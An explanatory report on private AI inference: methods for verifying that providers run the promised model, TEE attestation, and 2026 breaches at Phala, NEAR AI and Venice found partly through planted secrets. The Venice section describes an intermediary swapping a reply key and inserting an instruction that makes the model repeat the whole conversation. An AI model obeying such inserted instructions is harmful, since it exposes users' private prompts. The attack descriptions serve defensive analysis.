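Checking only part of the calculation takes less computation than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to all its intermediate numbers, then reveals those along one path through the model. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen layers and reports a single run with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Partial checks are good at finding changes that affect the whole model but can miss small ones. If an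 operator altered one layer out of 80, a check of eight random layers would miss it 90% of the time.

### Who is allowed to read the prompt?

| Method | What the user must trust | What it can detect | What the checker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE attestation | Chip makers, firmware, physical security | Changes to measured code and settings | Hashes and firmware versions |
| Exact rerun | The checker's hardware and weights | Any changed token | Prompt, answer, seed, weights |
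| TOPLOC | The same, plus the error limits | Another model, hidden instructions | Prompt, answer, fingerprint, weights |
| Token-DiFR | The same, plus honest runs for comparison | Compression, wrong settings, sampling faults | Prompt, answer, seed, weights |
| Model equality testing | A source of genuine answers | Large changes across many answers | Test prompts and answers |
| Full cryptographic proof | The proof's mathematics and software | Any departure from the proved calculation | Prompt, answer, proof |

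Every method in the table except attestation requires the checker to know the prompt. This is a problem for a confidential service, because an outside auditor would have to see patients' notes to rerun the clinic's requests.

Alves and colleagues propose checking answers with a second TEE. The operator publishes each request and its answer in encrypted form. If someone disputes the answer, a group of checkers reruns the request inside TEEs. Several key holders each store part of the decryption key and release their parts only to a TEE with a valid attestation. The group accepts the answer if at least two thirds of its members get exactly the same bytes.

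The design hides prompts from the human checkers but not necessarily from the operator. Alves and colleagues say that the operator never sees the prompts, but in their procedure the operator runs the model and encrypts the data, and using a TEE for that first run is optional. Publishing the ciphertexts also creates a risk, because someone with a stolen attestation key could pose as a checker's TEE, collect the parts of the decryption key and read every request that key can decrypt. Changing the decryption key regularly limits how many requests one theft exposes.

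A second TEE improves integrity but makes a leak more likely. Suppose each TEE has a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of the other. An attacker has to compromise both to alter an answer unnoticed, which has a probability of 0.01%. The attacker needs to compromise only one to read the prompt, which has a probability of about 2%. The failures are more likely to be independent if the TEEs use processors from different makers and belong to different companies. Both would still need the same type of GPU for an exact comparison.

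If the weights are public, the clinic can avoid this trade-off by rerunning its requests on its own computer, since it already has the notes and doesn't have to show them to anyone else. The computer can be slower than the service's, because nobody is waiting for the result and a check with TOPLOC or Token-DiFR needs only one pass over the finished text. The main obstacle is memory, since the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A clinic without enough memory could instead test the service with prompts about invented patients and let an outside auditor read them. Encryption makes these tests more effective, because a host that can't read the requests will find it hard to treat the tests differently from real requests.

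If the weights are secret, the clinic can't rerun the model itself, but it could ask for a cryptographic proof or a check inside another TEE. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) mentions AFTUNE, a system that rechecks selected parts of a calculation inside a TEE, so a company's model can stay private during an audit.

### Rare and targeted changes

Random checks are good at finding a provider that cheats all the time. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, because cheating less often would save little money. Their auditor poses as an ordinary user and demands proofs for a small number of answers. Each proof measures how far the model's scores were from those of an ideal calculation without rounding errors. If a provider cheats on a share α of requests and each check of a tampered answer detects it with probability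 d, then N checks find at least one case with probability

1 − (1 − αd)ᴺ.

If a provider alters 10% of its answers (α) and a check has a 1% chance of detecting an altered answer (d), about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching the provider. The same number of checks would have a 0.3% chance of catching an insurer that altered only one answer in 10,000.

Averaging can also hide a rare change. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 99% at temperature 1, but the insurer changes the answer to "no". Under a shared seed, the gap for that token will usually be around 4.6, the natural logarithm of the 99-to-1 odds. Averaged over a 400-token answer, that adds only about 0.01 to the gap. Karvonen and colleagues note that checking a batch of several thousand tokens verifies the batch as a whole, not each answer in it.

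Defenders can look at the largest gap as well as the average, since a gap of 4.6 stands out from rounding errors. They can also check every answer that leads to an important decision and randomly sample the rest. For the clinic, this might mean rerunning every answer about whether a treatment is justified, but only a few of its routine letters.

Another reply is to make cheating expensive. In the system by Alves and colleagues, operators put down a deposit S, which they lose if a check exposes them. An operator who gains G from an undetected false answer, and whose chance of being caught is π, expects to lose money when

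(1 − π)G < πS, or π > G / (G + S).

If a cheater would gain $50,000 by going undetected and lose a $1 million deposit if caught, checking a little under 5% of answers would be enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. But this deters only someone who cares about the average result. An attacker who badly wants to change one patient's answer may accept the risk, and forfeiting the deposit would not help the patient.

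Statistical tests can't settle a near tie. If "yes" and "no" are so close that rounding could determine the answer, a dishonest operator can choose either one and stay within the test's tolerance. An exact rerun on the same type of GPU would expose the choice if the service uses batch-invariant arithmetic.

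## How have private inference services in operation held up?

Most of the attacks described so far took place in laboratories, but intruders also attacked working services in 2026. One broke into a monitoring dashboard, and another reached an administrative function that had no password. As far as the published accounts show, the intruders did not watch memory accesses or attach equipment to a server.

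### Private inference for phone users

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle requests too demanding for a phone. It runs on Apple's own chips under a stripped-down operating system with no remote login. The user's device encrypts each request only for particular servers whose software appears in a public log. Apple publishes the software images and the source code of some security components so that researchers can examine them. Because Apple makes the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, its users do not get the separation of roles that Schneier describes as the purpose of a TEE.

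Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, announced in 2025, uses confidential VMs and GPUs in confidential mode. Another company relays the requests, which hides users' network addresses from Meta, and a third party keeps a log of the software's hashes. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. Outsiders know about it mainly from Google's technical brief and a review by the security firm NCC Group. The review found a timing leak in the relay that hides users' addresses.

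None of the three companies offers each user a separate model server. The relays make it hard for an attacker to steer a chosen person's prompt to a compromised machine, but they don't separate prompts that reach the same server.

### Services for businesses and developers

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells each customer of its Model Vault a separate deployment, so other companies cannot probe a customer's cache or influence its batches. The customer's own staff still share a server. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere added confidential computing on 16 September at no extra charge, using TDX or SEV-SNP processors and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode.

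Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can see customers' data, and that every answer comes with an attestation report. It registers the expected measurements with Intel's verification service, which compares them with those of the confidential VM when it starts. Kerner found it unclear whether this check happens only at startup or with every request. A startup check alone would not tie the report to a customer's own connection. At launch, outsiders also could not confirm that the software keeps no prompts, because Cohere had announced plans to publish its source code but had not yet done so.

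Phala and NEAR AI sell access to models that many customers share. Both use dstack, the toolkit that accepted a forged report from the TEE.fail researchers. According to the dstack project, an agent inside each confidential VM produces attestations and fetches keys from a key service, which runs in its own TEE. The key service releases keys only to VMs that satisfy rules stored on a public blockchain. Outsiders can read much of the software and compare it with the attestations. NEAR AI also publishes its configuration files, and the blockchain records the hash of each new configuration, as *Is private inference real yet?* notes. Venice, a reseller, forwards encrypted prompts to servers built this way.

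The leading AI laboratories have published designs for private inference. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want only the user and the model to have access to a prompt, but they treat the user's ability to audit the software as optional. Users who cannot audit it must trust the model's owner as well as the hardware, so a laboratory could follow the design and still ask customers to trust its claim that it keeps no prompts. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had also published a white paper, said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference.

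All the services in the table are designed so that only code inside the protected servers can read a prompt. They differ more in what outsiders can inspect.

| Service | Software that reads prompts | What outsiders can inspect | Who shares the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's | Software images, public log, some source code | All users |
| Meta Private Processing | Meta's | Log of hashes, outside review | All users |
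| Google Private AI Compute | Google's | Technical brief, outside review | All users |
| Cohere Model Vault | Cohere's | Attestation reports; source code planned | One customer's staff |
| Phala | Gateway and model server | Source code, attestation reports | All customers |
| NEAR AI | Proxy and SGLang | Source code, configurations, attestation reports | All customers |
| Venice's encrypted mode | Its suppliers' | The suppliers' evidence, Venice's developer documentation | All customers |

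### Two million planted secrets

On 19 November 2026 the security company Dragos published a test of what AI providers do with prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the company planted secrets in about two million prompts. Each prompt contained a unique web link and login credentials, such as keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud. Someone could learn a secret only by reading the prompt that contained it, so any use of a secret revealed a leak.

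Attackers broke into three providers, the first in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach. Dragos had sent that provider a couple of hundred keys during a few short periods in late October, each in a single request. The thief copied every request from those periods, including some that the provider rejected before a model ran, so the thief was copying traffic where it first arrived. In a service that decrypts prompts only inside a TEE, an intruder at that point would have copied ciphertext.

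The test also found providers that broke their promises. Some offer "zero data retention", meaning they do not store prompts after answering them. One Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret links from more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. In another case, someone posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it in a prompt. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link to the provider, so the person must have had a stored copy.

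Planted secrets can prove a leak, but their silence is weaker evidence. A thief who reads prompts without trying the keys leaves no trace. If a thief copies a share c of the requests and tries a share u of the stolen keys, then N planted keys reveal the theft with probability

1 − (1 − cu)ᴺ.

If a thief copies 1% of requests and tries one in ten of the keys in them, 200 keys would reveal the theft only 18% of the time, and 2,000 keys 86% of the time. The method can also make a leak appear to have happened in the wrong place. For example, one key passed through a company that was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to a marketplace, where a seller read the key.

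OpenRouter forwards customers' requests to many providers. On 22 November it announced that it had removed three of them and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model (*Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*, 2026). Some of these removals were precautionary. The company said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. By 1 December it had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

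### Phala's developer bypass mode

One of the three was apparently Phala, which runs all its inference in TEEs. Miller names Phala on the basis of a post on X, and two other facts support this. OpenRouter lists Phala's preliminary incident report among the providers' announcements, and OpenRouter's traffic to Phala, previously 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, stopped after 11 November.

According to Miller, the Phala breach happened because the server was running in a developer bypass mode and the attacker also broke into a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller concludes that a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft.

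Problems with Phala's service had been reported before the November breach. In May, *Is private inference real yet?* reported that every Phala model started from a development image that let the operator log in remotely. The login was part of the measured configuration, so anyone who examined the attestation could see it, but a client's only option was to refuse the service. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, also reported that Phala's live traffic was passing through software in a development bypass mode. It isn't established that either problem caused the breach.

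An attestation check could have exposed such a server if the bypass mode appeared in the measured configuration, as the remote login did in May. The client would have needed a list of approved production builds and a rule to reject everything else. Phala tells auditors to obtain the list of accepted configurations independently and to confirm that its gateway does not forward a request when verification fails.

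But most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter, and a customer who sends an ordinary request through an intermediary like this has no direct connection to the TEE, so they depend on the intermediary to verify the provider before passing on the prompt. Phala describes a gateway meant to solve this problem, with encryption and signed receipts that accompany a request along its whole route.

Earlier in the year, an attacker had targeted a different Phala service, for customers who run their own confidential VMs. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) explains that a flaw in a management interface let the attacker add a malicious startup script to customers' VMs. The script may have read secrets after the VMs decrypted them. According to Phala's timeline, the attacker made the first change at 22:26 on 31 May. A customer noticed something odd at 14:47 the next day, before Phala's monitoring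 detected it, and Phala fixed the flaw an hour later.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic had warned about such interfaces. Administrators who cannot log in to a VM may still be able to stop it, copy it or change its security settings through the provider's management system. Because dstack measures startup scripts, the altered VMs should have produced new measurements, and a client with a fixed list of accepted configurations would have refused to connect. That refusal would not have protected secrets that the script read at startup, before any client connected. To protect those secrets, the key service would have had to reject the new configuration.

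### NEAR AI's open control route

NEAR AI's servers had their TEEs switched on when the service was breached. Its *Security Incident Report* (9 November 2026) attributes the breach to a flaw in SGLang that let an attacker run code on one inference server. Miller describes a longer chain of errors.

SGLang has control routes, web addresses through which an administrator can manage the running server. One of them loads new weights by turning the data it receives back into program objects, and carefully prepared data can make the server run code during this conversion. An administrator password should protect the route, but NEAR AI's configuration files never set one. The only remaining protection was NEAR AI's proxy, the program that decrypts requests and passes them to SGLang. A bug in the proxy let an outside request reach one of the control routes, and between 6 and 8 November an attacker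 used it to run malicious code.

In both accounts, the failure was in software inside the TEE, but they imply different remedies. SGLang's developers would need to fix a flaw in SGLang, while a missing password and a faulty proxy were NEAR AI's own mistakes. NEAR AI mentions neither mistake in its report. Its customers have reason to ask about both, because another control route could become dangerous in the same way.

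According to NEAR AI, the attacker could have observed requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them on 8 November. From there the attacker reached other systems and downloaded account details of about 100 users of a discontinued chat service. The attacker also retrieved chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that were not running in a TEE. Two customers' access keys appeared in logs, and NEAR AI revoked them. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored conversations or uploaded files from the chat service.

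No attestation check would have caught this. The server started with the published software and configuration, so its measurement was correct and stayed correct during the attack. If the clinic had used this server, every check on its list could have passed while the attacker read its patients' notes. Only someone who read the attested configuration and understood what the open route could do would have found the problem.

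SC Media's *Significant security flaws flagged in LangSmith, SGLang* had already reported flaws in SGLang that could let attackers run code remotely. In October 2026, Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* disclosed that a configuration error had triggered an SGLang bug that exposed parts of the KV cache across requests. A TEE would not have prevented that either, since the exposure happened inside the model server.

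### Venice's reply key

The weakness reported in Venice's service involves the key used to encrypt answers, and it requires no flaw in the server's memory protection or in the encryption of the prompt. A user's software encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it, and also sends a public key with which the TEE should encrypt the answer. In the format Venice uses, this reply key travels in a header outside the encrypted part. Miller adds that Venice's own server rewrites the header on every request, as its developer documentation shows.

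Write E(K, M) for a message M encrypted with the public key K. The user's software sends

E(TEE key, prompt), reply key = user's key.

An insider at Venice, or an intruder on its servers, can leave the first part alone and change the second:

E(TEE key, prompt), reply key = attacker's key.

The TEE decrypts the prompt correctly but returns the answer encrypted with the attacker's key. The attacker reads the answer, and could then encrypt it with the user's key and pass it on so that nothing seems wrong.

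KTibow, the security researcher who reported the weakness, wrote on 25 November that Venice or Phala could also recover the conversation by inserting an instruction to repeat all previous content and then reading the reply. This claim is more serious than the first because it means the format protects neither half of the exchange from the intermediary. Miller's account describes what someone could do with the weakness and does not report any theft.

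The attack could succeed even if the TEE's attestation was valid throughout. Like the relay attacks on TLS, it works because nothing binds together two things that are each genuine. The user's software could bind them by encrypting the whole conversation and the reply key together as one authenticated message. An attacker could still replace the whole message with their own, but could not add to the user's conversation or redirect its answer. The software would also have to refuse the older format, because otherwise an intermediary could ask it to fall back.

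| Incident | Kind of failure | Attestation check that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Phala inference, November | Protection not in use, plus a breached dashboard outside the TEE | Accept only production builds, if the measurement covers the mode |
| Phala customers' VMs, May and June | Management interface outside the TEE | Accept only reviewed configurations |
| NEAR AI, November | Flawed code and settings inside the TEE | None |
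| Venice, reported in November | Reply key handled outside the encryption | None |

### What the volunteer auditors saw

Much of the evidence about these services comes from volunteers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of dstack or the Phala, NEAR AI and Venice services that depend on it. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) covered parts of two code repositories and took two consultants less than three weeks. It could not have covered configuration files that NEAR AI wrote the following year. Miller also knows of no private inference provider that offers a bug bounty for this software.

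A volunteer typically downloads the attestation evidence and looks for something the host could change without altering the measurement. This method is well suited to finding problems such as an unmeasured setting or a development image. It is less suited to finding NEAR AI's problem, where the attacker was an outsider and the dangerous setting was already measured.

teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, came close to finding it anyway. Its reviewers had examined dozens of NEAR AI's software images since July. In August they noted that SGLang's control routes required no password, and in September that only the proxy kept outside requests from reaching those routes. The company acknowledges on its incident page that they did not notice that one route could run code or that the proxy had a flaw.

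NEAR AI could have closed the route in August by setting a password, without knowing about either of the other flaws. The published accounts do not show whether anyone at NEAR AI read the review. Public code lets outsiders look for mistakes, but the operator still has to act on what they find.

Volunteers reviewed the relevant code four times between March and November and missed the problem with Venice's reply key each time. Miller did one of these reviews. He is also an original contributor to dstack, so his view that the TEEs worked is not entirely independent, though he is open about what he missed. Professional reviewers can also miss problems, as Trail of Bits did with the relay attack on Meta's service.

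### Did the hardware do its job?

Miller writes that the TEE did its job at NEAR AI while vulnerable software let the attacker in. The evidence supports this claim about the hardware, since none of the reports describes an attacker who decrypted a confidential VM's memory from outside or stole a processor's signing key. The Phala breach doesn't test the protection, because it was not being used properly there.

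However, this record provides little evidence about side-channel attacks. A host can watch memory accesses without leaving a trace in an attestation report, and a planted key exposes an attacker only if they try to use it. Attackers also tend to choose the easiest way in, so few need the harder attacks shown in laboratories as long as servers can be controlled without a password.

NEAR AI, by contrast, says that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software running inside the trusted execution environment. This second reading is more useful for the clinic because one such vulnerability on a shared model server can expose every user's requests.

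This doesn't mean the clinic would be safer without a TEE. Miller observes that TEE providers carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic but apparently account for one of the three removals. Each removal counts one provider, whatever its size, so TEE providers' share of the providers tested would be a better comparison than their share of traffic. One case is also too few to estimate a rate. The largest theft in Dragos's study was of a kind that a properly used TEE should stop.

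TEE services also leave better evidence after a failure. Because NEAR AI's configurations were public and tied to measurements, outsiders could work out which settings had been in use and how the attacker got in. Customers of an ordinary provider usually have only the company's explanation of what happened.

OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously, and it is checking whether providers forward requests to third parties. Planted secrets could complement attestation well in a TEE service. They can reveal a theft whether it happened through a dashboard, a model server or a reply header, but only if the thief tries to use what they stole.
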